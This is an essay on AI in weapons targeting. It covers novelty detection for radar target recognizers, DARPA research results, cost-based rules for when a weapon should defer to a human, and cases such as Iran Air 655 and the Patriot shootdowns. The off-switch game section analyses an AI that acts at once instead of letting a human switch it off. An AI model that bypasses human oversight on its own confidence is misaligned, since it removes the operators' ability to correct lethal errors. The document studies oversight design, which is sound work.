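| Random noise | 100% | no right label exists |

The detector was perfect on photographs and noise, which look nothing like radar images of tanks. On radar images, its alarms were a poor guide to whether the classifier was wrong. For one network, it flagged 109 of the 114 steep-angle images, more than for any other, yet the network classified about 80 per cent of those correctly. Missing the classifier's errors is more dangerous. On real images from familiar angles, the weakest of the four networks made 417 errors, and the detector passed 223 of them as familiar. Rainey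 and colleagues conclude that such detection cannot substitute for a measure of performance.

Some of the false alarms may come from the unusual training images, since clean pictures look strange beside noisy ones. The steep-angle set is also small and has only two kinds of vehicle. More importantly, the test included no radar images of unfamiliar vehicles. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, distinguishes "near" novelty, where an unseen class resembles the known ones, from "far" novelty, where the whole picture differs. A newly fielded armoured vehicle would be near novelty, while photographs in a radar test are close to the extreme of far novelty.

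The real images came from MSTAR, the 1990s radar collection. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), MSTAR was recorded under ideal conditions, so results on it cannot show that recognition is solved. Aerial and satellite imagery in general has been studied less than ordinary photographs. *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods suit it poorly because labelled data are scarce, scenes contain structure at many scales, and conditions shift a lot. Its method, which uses a model trained on remote-sensing images and text, outperformed earlier ones on several benchmarks with few labelled examples.

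All these tests give the software an image to score, but in the field the detection step must first draw a box around the object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, therefore counts unknown objects that the software overlooks as well as those it mistakes for known ones. An overlooked object never sets off an alarm, but in the invented system it does not become a target either.

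### What DARPA's programmes found

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the SAIL-ON programme on this problem from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) says the programme kept the ten teams that built AI agents apart from the six that tested them, so that the builders could not prepare for a particular surprise. The testers let an agent work normally, then changed something without notice. A detection counted only if the agent raised its first alarm after the change.

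Monopoly was one of the test beds. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that came first on most measures in an independent evaluation. The agent correctly detected 75 to 90 per cent of changes to attributes such as rents, 40 to 48 per cent of new classes of object or action, and 32 to 52 per cent of changes to the layout of the board. Yet on the hardest layout changes, where it detected only 32 per cent, it won 82 per cent of its games. Holder and colleagues likewise report that, across the whole programme, performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting it.

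A robust recogniser may label a snow-covered tank correctly without flagging it as new. Learning from a mistaken strike may be harder. An agent playing Monopoly can lose a game, observe the new rent and win the next ten. A system that only classifies images needs correct labels from another source before it can adapt, and after a mistaken strike those may never arrive. Scheirer's *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, a set of lessons from a participant, calls detecting and characterising novelty "really hard". It also warns of "nuisance novelty", changes that set off alarms but don't matter to the task.

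SAIL-ON had a military test bed too. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. When the missiles' range increases, the agent in the paper's example does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles destroy.

A sister programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), studied whether a system could predict its own performance. DARPA's programme summary, *CAML*, says that current learning systems could not communicate how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report results from the defence company BAE Systems. They generated 80,000 images for a simulated self-driving car, in conditions that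 included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained a network on half of them to judge the distance to obstacles. A second model learned which patterns of activity inside the network went with which conditions. If a pattern normally seen in sunshine appeared in the dark, the network was probably handling the image badly.

The system identified more than 95 per cent of the conditions that affected performance, and predicted the network's pattern of activity correctly in 90 per cent of trials. Its performance estimates scored between 80 and 99 per cent, depending on how finely it could divide up the conditions. These results are strong, but they come from a simulation in which the designers chose the weather. They suggest that a weapon could give a useful warning about dusk or snow if its designers had included those conditions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) raises a more basic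 problem. A system assesses itself largely on data from its own version of the task, so if that version is wrong, the assessment may be wrong as well.

### What theory rules out

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that better engineering will not remove some of this difficulty. In their set-up, a learner is trained only on examples from a familiar distribution, then must classify familiar cases correctly and flag cases from a new one. Detection is learnable for a given collection of pairs of familiar and new distributions if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate on every pair. They showed that no algorithm can do this if the collection contains every possible pair.

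A detector cannot reliably tell that a situation is new when the same image could show either a familiar case or a new one. Suppose the training data contain aerial images of a certain type of long-roofed building, always a barracks, and some such buildings are now schools. The detector must treat identical images alike. If one in 100 now shows a school, it makes the fewest errors by passing them all as familiar, but if 60 in 100 do, it makes fewer by flagging them all as new. Because the training data contain only barracks, they give no information about how many of these buildings are now schools.

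Fang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and new data do not overlap. Roughly, a finite set of examples leaves too many possible borders between the two. But they also found cases where detection can be learned, including images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They advise designing different detectors for different settings rather than expecting a universal method. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the limits to AUROC, another performance measure.

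Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and new cases is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a looser definition of learning. They also proved that detection is learnable under that definition when new cases always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties like this. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee of detecting every kind of novelty, but they don't limit how well a particular detector can do in a particular theatre. In war, though, the enemy partly controls the gap between familiar and new cases, and may try to close it by disguising military vehicles as civilian lorries.

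### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose the invented system has a detector that catches 95 per cent of new cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. The radar evidence suggests a real detector would do worse. In a day, this one would catch 19 of the 20 new cases, miss one, and wrongly flag 249 of the 4,980 familiar ones. About 7 per cent of its 268 alarms would be real.

The low figure comes more from the rarity of new cases than from the quality of the detector. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent would leave 25 false alarms beside the 19 real ones, but a stricter threshold on the same detector usually misses more new cases too. Conditions can also raise the false-alarm rate. For three of Rainey and colleagues' four networks, the detector flagged about 30 per cent of real radar images from familiar angles. If a change of season did the same here, about 1,500 familiar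 objects would trigger alarms each day. The person or system handling the alarms, discussed in the next section, would have little time for each.

The one case that the detector misses is unlikely to be random. If a new object resembles a tank in the network's internal representation, that resemblance will tend to produce both a high score for "tank" and a low novelty score. The detector is therefore weakest on the objects that the weapon is most likely to attack by mistake.

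The 95 per cent catch rate is uncertain because testers can measure it only on new cases they already have. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on distinguishing very similar classes, omits one common measure partly because estimating its threshold requires a validation dataset. For a weapon, that dataset would have to resemble unexpected situations that have not yet occurred.

### When only the meaning is new

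The novelty detectors described above calculate their scores from the image alone. If a barracks has become a school but looks exactly as it did before, its score is the same. The detector in the example flags 5 per cent of familiar-looking images, regardless of whether the situation has changed. If all 20 of a day's new cases looked familiar, on average it would flag one by chance and pass the other 19.

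Feldman and colleagues point out that a training exercise between allies can look like war. Chadwick and colleagues list changes to their fighter-jet scenario, including new no-fire zones and limits on when an attack is permitted. A new no-fire zone may make the strike unlawful without changing anything in the picture.

As with the child by the roadside, doing better than chance requires context *c* beyond the image *x*, such as a register of schools or a current list of restricted areas. Two cases with the same image may differ in context, and a detector given both *x* and *c* can then distinguish cases that an image detector cannot. The Monopoly agent probably did well on changed rents partly because it could compare many of them with a stored list.

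Models that combine images with language could make these comparisons without a programmer listing each one. A model with access to the register could detect that a supposed barracks shares its address with a primary school. It is still uncertain how far this reduces targeting errors. SAIL-ON ended in 2023, and in 2025 Holder and colleagues still listed combining language models with live sensor data as future research. Wang and colleagues' use of language improves detection in aerial images, but a more accurate description of a building's roof doesn't reveal who is inside.

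Contextual information can introduce its own errors. A model that relied on the outdated intelligence reportedly behind the Minab strike would have found no mismatch between the building and the record. Other facts are too recent to have been recorded. If villagers climbed into an army lorry ten minutes ago, a system would have no information about them unless it had observed them boarding or received a message from someone who had.

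## When should the system ask a human instead of acting?

An operator may have received that message, or may be able to reach someone who watched the villagers board. The best reason for a weapon to ask before it strikes is that a human may have information its sensors cannot supply. American policy included this idea as early as 2012. Under the Pentagon's directive of that year, as Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe it in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should either seek their input before continuing or terminate the engagement.

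A weapon that detects a possible target can engage, hold fire or ask a human operator what to do. Asking is a form of deference, which means leaving a decision to the operator instead of acting on the model's answer.

### From refusing to answer to asking for help

In 1957 C. K. Chow studied character-reading machines that could decline to classify a character. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states the rule that grew out of this line of work. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount *c* for a refusal. If the machine's chance of being right is *s*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *s*, so it should answer only when *s* is at least 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.05, it answers when it is at least 95 per cent likely to be right.

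This "reject option" doesn't take into account how well a human would handle the cases the machine passes on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. The reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They call the method that accounts for the human's performance "learning to defer", and prove that the reject option is the special case in which the human does equally well on every case. In a simple version with two thresholds, the model answers "no" below the lower one and "yes" above the upper one, and passes on the cases in between. For a weapon, those three outcomes are holding fire, engaging and asking a human.

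Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train the classifier and the deferral decision together. The network gets one extra output, for deferral, and training strengthens that output on examples the human expert labelled correctly. In the ideal case, the system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. But the training requires a record of the expert's decisions on similar cases, and no such record exists for a vehicle that has never appeared before. The deferral output therefore lacks relevant training data, as the classifier does.

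*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that uses a language model to list its possible next steps as multiple-choice options, always including "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 examples, removes the unlikely options, and the robot asks a human if more than one remains. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. In a real kitchen, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent without help, and asked in 67 per cent of trials. A simpler method needed help in 81 per cent of trials to do as well. The method's guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same source as the 400 examples and the human answers faithfully, and both conditions are harder to meet in war.

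### The rule for a weapon

Let *p* be the chance that a detected object is a lawful target. Suppose a wrongful strike costs 100, a missed target 5 and a question 0.5, and that the human gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the target is lawful. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. The expected costs are:

- engaging: 100(1 − *p*), because the strike is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*
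- holding fire: 5*p*, because the weapon misses a lawful target with probability *p*
- asking: 0.5 + 0.1 × 5*p* + 0.1 × 100(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 10.5 − 9.5*p*

Holding fire and asking have the same expected loss when 5*p* = 10.5 − 9.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.72. Asking and engaging have the same expected loss when 10.5 − 9.5*p* = 100 − 100*p*, which gives *p* = 0.989. The weapon should hold fire when *p* is below 0.72, ask a human when it is between the two values, and engage when it is above 0.989.

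| *p* | Engage | Hold fire | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 2.50 | 5.75 | Hold fire |
| 0.80 | 20.00 | 4.00 | 2.90 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1.48 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1.05 | Engage |

If the weapon couldn't ask a human, it would switch from holding to engaging at 0.952. Asking is most valuable around that point, where holding and engaging are equally bad.

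The result depends heavily on the human. If the human errs half the time, the answer carries no information. The expected penalty for asking is then the average of the penalties for engaging and holding, plus 0.5 for the question. This is always higher than the smaller of the two, so asking is never best. With these penalties, asking is not worthwhile at any value of *p* once the error rate reaches about 45 per cent. A human who approves everything is no help either, since asking then amounts to engaging with an extra penalty of 0.5. The next section covers how often real operators err.

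People's error rates also change during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) built a system that accounts for this using the time and the expert's recent record. They tested it on everyday photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, the combined accuracy of human and machine rose from 90.4 per cent with ordinary deferral to 93.7 per cent with the new system. The smallest gain among the three annotators was from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent.

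This works by giving a tired expert fewer cases, which is awkward for a weapon. If the operator's error rate doubles to 20 per cent, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.85 and 0.98, so the weapon would strike without asking at a lower value of *p* than before. Mou and colleagues warn that such a shift can reduce human oversight when the model is wrong. A designer could let fatigue raise the lower threshold but not change the upper one. This would mean some extra questions and missed targets, and finding a rested operator would be better still.

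### Novelty corrupts the estimate

The rule takes *p* as given, but a weapon has only an estimate of it. The forest-clearing machine scored 0.936 for "tank". A weapon that used this score as *p* would ask, and the operator could spare the forester. With the longer boom, the machine scored 0.997, so the weapon would engage without asking. The method that Ren and colleagues used might not ask in either case, because "tank" is the only label that survives the earlier example's cut-off of 0.10.

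Even a well-calibrated score isn't *p*, because it gives only the probability that the label is correct. Suppose a vehicle is 99 per cent likely to be an army lorry, and 5 per cent of army lorries in the district are carrying civilians. If only the lorries without civilians are lawful targets, *p* is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, and the weapon should ask. If it treated 0.99 as *p*, it would engage. The 5 per cent estimate has to come from people who know the district, and it can change overnight.

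A novelty alarm can correct part of the error. In the invented system, about 7 per cent of alarms concern objects that are new. Suppose the detector flags an object with a score of 0.995, that the score is right for familiar objects, and that half of the new objects with such scores are lawful targets. Then *p* is 0.93 × 0.995 + 0.07 × 0.5, or 0.96, and the weapon should ask. An alarm that is false 93 times in 100 can still justify a question, because a wrongful strike is 200 times as bad as asking. The figure of half is a guess, but the weapon should still ask unless more than about 90 per cent of those new objects are lawful targets.

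### What should trigger the question?

Suppose 100 of the day's 5,000 objects have an estimated *p* above 0.72, including 60 above 0.989. A weapon that consults a human only when its confidence is low would refer 40 objects and strike the other 60 on its own. A weapon that consults a human before every strike would refer all 100. One that consults a human at any sign of novelty would refer 268, mostly cars and sheds that it would not have struck anyway.

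Asking a human when the software's confidence is low takes little effort, but it misses objects that the software misidentifies with high confidence. Asking when an object looks novel catches some of these, but not a former barracks whose appearance hasn't changed. The weapon can use both triggers. If it asks on low confidence and also whenever the novelty detector flags one of the 60 objects it would otherwise strike each day, false alarms would add only about three questions a day. If a change of season pushed the false-alarm rate to 30 per cent, they would add 18, which is still manageable.

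Always asking makes sense if nobody can confirm that the top scores are reliable. If 99.5 per cent of the 60 objects are lawful targets, striking them all without asking has an expected loss of 30, compared with 63 for asking about each. If the true figure is 98 per cent, the expected loss is 120 for striking and about 71 for asking. Asking is therefore better if more than about 1.1 per cent of the highest-scoring objects are not lawful targets. By the rule of three, testers would need about 270 independent, error-free tests on such objects, in current conditions, to rule that out. Until testers have those results, asking before every strike is the safer policy, provided that the human is as good as the rule assumes.

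Recent work on robots and software agents mostly favours asking questions selectively rather than constantly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks only when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks with a simulated user, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. The selective assistant also asked less when the user could easily correct a mistake. A wrongful strike can't be corrected, so the same reasoning supports more questions for weapons than for household robots.

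In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), twenty participants supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking its object labels. A fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds. A learned policy also took into account whether help was likely to work. With the learned policy, participants received 10.7 alerts per session instead of 17.0 and reported a lower workload, and the robot explored 678 square metres instead of 596. But a robot that has stopped moving provides direct evidence that something is wrong, whereas a weapon that mislabels a forestry machine keeps working normally, and its developers may never find out whether asking a human would have helped.

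Learned triggers also did well in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A predictor trained to spot uncertain actions was a better guide to when to call an expert than the visual distance from stored examples or the spread of the model's probabilities. Those two signals are similar to the novelty and low-confidence triggers. A trained predictor still depends on its training data, so an unfamiliar weapon or disguise could make it fail too.

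In a test of general-purpose AI models on long tasks, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that no leading model naturally asked at the best time. Some never asked, while one asked in 52 per cent of sessions. Asking late is the greater danger for a weapon, because by then it may have begun an irreversible action.

Sometimes the system should gather more information before deciding or asking a human. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) argues that a robot that detects its own uncertainty should choose a response that fits the problem rather than always stopping. A drone with fuel to spare could view the forest machine from the other side, which might show whether the boom is a gun. Another pass over the former barracks may reveal nothing new, so the weapon should ask a human in that case.

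### What the operator needs to know

Many questions that software agents ask are useless. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate computers for users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53 per cent concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24 per cent concerned one the user had left out. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so the task failed. It succeeded when the agent worked from the original request and asked nothing.

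A weapon that displays "Tank, 94 per cent. Engage?" can lead to a similar failure, because it asks the operator to confirm a label without showing what is in doubt. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier method that models how a listener will understand a request and chooses more specific wording when a short request would be ambiguous. For the forest machine, a useful message would include the image, the fact that the long tube accounts for most of the score, and a warning that the object as a whole is unlike the training examples. For the former barracks, it would give the date of the record that calls the building a barracks and ask whether anyone has a newer one. The operator also needs to know how much time they have to answer and what the weapon will do if they don't. The "option not listed here" that Ren and colleagues included is worth copying,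 since the right answer may be "forestry machine".

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) separates asking an expert from handing over the decision. Even a biased answer can be useful evidence, as when a weather forecaster always predicts temperatures too high and the listener subtracts the usual error. But suppose a weapon asks before every strike, puts *p* at 0.995, and gets a "no" from an operator who errs 10 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule lowers *p* only to 0.957, which is still above the 0.952 at which engaging beats holding fire. A weapon that treated the refusal only as evidence would strike anyway. A refusal should instead be final, because overriding it is no longer deference and relies most on the software's estimate where novelty may have corrupted it.

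### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes a more general argument for deference. It models a robot built to do what is best for a human but uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with switching off worth zero. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*. A rational human who knows *U* allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. In the weapon example, a strike is worth +5 compared with holding fire if the target is lawful,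 and −100 if it is not. At *p* = 0.97, striking at once is worth 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, while waiting for a perfectly informed human is worth 0.97 × 5, or 4.85.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. If the human's choice is unrelated to *U*, waiting is no better than the best alternative, as with an operator who errs half the time in the rule above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and shows that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

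The argument applies only partly to weapons. In the game, the robot is unsure what the human wants, and the human knows. A commander clearly does not want a forestry machine attacked, but the weapon may be unsure whether the object is one. An operator looking at the same blurred image may not know either. The game fits better when the commander's aims have changed, for instance when the weapon has not yet received word of a new no-fire zone.

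The game also counts only the value to one human. The people in the lorry are not players, and an operator who wants an unlawful strike could approve one and still count as "rational". The game assumes that waiting does no harm and that an answer always comes, and neither holds when an enemy is jamming the link. A classifier with a hand-written threshold is also not designed to maximise value to its operator, so it will defer only if somebody builds that in. The game is still useful as a warning to designers that overconfident software will not ask a human, as the forest machine illustrates.

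### Putting lives on a cost scale

The rule treats one wrongful strike as equal to 20 missed targets, and many people will reject any such exchange. It can also look precise when its inputs are made up. The ratio is open to dispute, but any threshold for engaging implies one, even if nobody writes it down. The invented system's original threshold of 0.90 is right only if a wrongful strike is 9 times as bad as a missed target, since 0.90 ÷ 0.10 is 9. Writing the ratio down at least lets a commander or a lawyer see it and object.

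Doubling the harm assigned to a wrongful strike from 100 to 200 raises the upper threshold only from 0.989 to 0.994, but raises the lower one from 0.72 to 0.84. If the harm is infinite, the weapon should hold fire unless it is certain, and it should not ask, because a human can approve a wrongful strike too. Anyone who treats the harm as infinite must also oppose strikes by soldiers, since they also make mistakes.

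A better version of the objection is that some acts need a different kind of justification, whatever the result of the calculation. Devitt (2020) proposes something similar in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A drone could navigate on rational belief, acting on the best available odds, but it would need knowledge to use lethal force. Knowledge here means a true belief produced by a reliable process that has also been checked, with appropriate human input. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally confirms targets through its camera, an operator and separate intelligence. If it loses contact and has only the camera, it may have to withdraw, even if the picture is clear.

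This rules out some strikes that the cost rule would allow, such as one based on a single score of 0.997. It protects against the forest machine better than a higher threshold does, because a second source is less likely to share the classifier's mistake. Somebody must still decide how reliable a process has to be, which again means setting a number. The two approaches combine fairly easily. The system can rule out strikes that fail the required checks, then use expected costs to decide among the rest.

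### Too many questions

Frequent questions to a human seem to defeat the purpose of autonomy, and a weapon that must ask before every strike is in effect semi-autonomous. The burden is small for an operator who supervises one system. If it asks 40 questions a day and each takes a minute to answer, the operator spends 40 minutes on them. With 20 such systems, the operator would have to answer 800 questions a day, which would take more than 13 hours.

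*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for software agents that share one human. It proves that ranking questions by considering each agent separately is not optimal, because each question delays the others. Its method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with standard rules for when to ask. Agents could also continue other work while waiting and withdraw a question if they found the answer. A drone could likewise keep tracking a vehicle while its question waits, and cancel the question if the vehicle turns out to be towing a plough. But the model assumes that the human always answers correctly, which is least likely when the queue is long.

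In the cost rule, a longer queue raises the penalty for asking. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, asking remains the best choice for some values of *p* until that penalty reaches about 3.8, roughly three-quarters of the penalty for missing a target. Above 3.8, the weapon should hold fire when *p* is below 0.952 and engage when it is higher. A commander who finds that too risky can assign fewer weapons to each operator, or have the weapons hold fire whenever they would have asked. The second option gives up some lawful targets but doesn't depend on a human answering.

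## Does a human asked for a decision judge better than the machine?

The rule for when a weapon should ask a human assumed that the operator is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and asking stopped being worthwhile at an error rate of about 45 per cent. Militaries publish almost nothing on how often their own operators are wrong. The evidence comes mainly from inquiries into a few disasters, experiments in which people identify aircraft under time pressure, and disputed accounts from Gaza and Iran.

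### What a person can add

An operator can know things that the weapon's sensors cannot supply. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. Petrov could doubt the alarm without having seen that fault before, because he knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start.

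A person can also limit the damage from a fault. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares radar-hunting drones that need an operator's approval for each strike with fully autonomous ones. If both have the same fault, the operator can stop after the first mistake, while the autonomous drone can keep attacking the wrong objects until it runs out of ammunition. The operator can consider whether a particular radar is in a city. People's mistakes also vary more than those of identical weapons, which tend to fail in the same way.

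Responsibility is the other common argument for a human decision, since an inquiry can question a person and a court can punish one.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents this as a case of a crew overruling a correct machine, and says that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), however, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, though it did collect accurate sensor data, which showed the airliner climbing.

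The crew made the identification. An operator checking the aircraft's transponder picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced an F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield that the airliner had just left. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack. Three others believed the same, though the inquiry could not establish that they had done so independently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew also concluded that the slow airliner was flying at the speed of a fighter. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than five minutes to decide.

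The context that humans are supposed to add made matters worse, because it made an attack seem more likely. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield, which served both military and civilian flights, and the airliner had taken off 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the crew's errors had probably not changed the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was reviewing his own service, but if he was right, the crew's default label for unknown aircraft mattered more than the data they misread.

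### Two Patriot shootdowns

During the Iraq war of 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted the system's wrong classification of an aircraft. On the night of 22 March they shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both people aboard. The British Ministry of Defence summarises the inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The software's criteria for identifying these missiles were broad enough to cover types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Patriot crew checked for an identification signal but received none because the Tornado's transponder had a fault.

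The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

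*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened next. Commanders now wanted a person to check before Patriot fired, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or did not remember that in automatic mode the first available launcher would then fire by itself. It did, and with no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile's seeker found an American F-18, whose pilot died.

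Before the war, the army trained Patriot crews with rote drills, which Hawley argues made their skills brittle in the same sense as the software. The army later added incidents like these to its training, but similar ones still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when an exercise departed from its script. An operator's experience, like a machine's training data, may not cover a novel situation.

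We can't calculate an error rate for operators from these cases, because inquiries seldom examine an operator who correctly declined to fire. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, but that count excludes decisions not to fire. In the older Maven figures, analysts were more accurate than the software, which suggests that people can judge better when they have time to look.

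The record on responsibility is also mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody on the *Vincennes* would face discipline. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew would not be disciplined either, and that investigators found no negligence. After the F-18 was shot down, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Having a person in the decision gave investigators someone to question, and they learned a good deal about displays and training. People were rarely punished, and punishing the last person to press a button would not have fixed the causes.

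### When every source agrees

Ramos had far better information than the Patriot crew. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

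Agreement among observers is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose a commander thinks a figure is equally likely to be an enemy or a friend, and each observer is right 90 per cent of the time. One report of "enemy" raises the odds to 9 to 1. Three independent reports raise them to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, so the chance of error is about 0.14 per cent. If the second and third observers merely adopt the first one's view, the commander still hears three reports of "enemy", but the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the chance of error is 10 per cent.

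Ramos's snipers and gunners were watching the same smoky ridge, and the intercepts had led them to expect an enemy there, so their reports may not have been independent. The crew members on the *Vincennes* who agreed that the airliner was descending may also have influenced one another. Ramos uses his mistake to argue that machines should inform lethal decisions in ground combat but not make them. His experience supports letting machines inform these decisions better than it supports leaving the decisions to humans, since an elite platoon still got it wrong despite its advantages.

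### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested and whether the advice was right.

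When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore increase reliance on it. Switching was not always a mistake, because about half the advice was right. On average, participants had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, so they did not defer only to machines.

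In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3 per cent of the cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public followed it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the study cannot show that military training caused it.

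Those percentages probably understate the influence of bad advice, since anyone who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

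Advice that is wrong half the time is also unlike the output of a good targeting system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If so, improving a classifier could make operators less likely to catch its rare mistakes on novel objects. The experiments also did not test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, which operators must do whenever novelty detection misses something.

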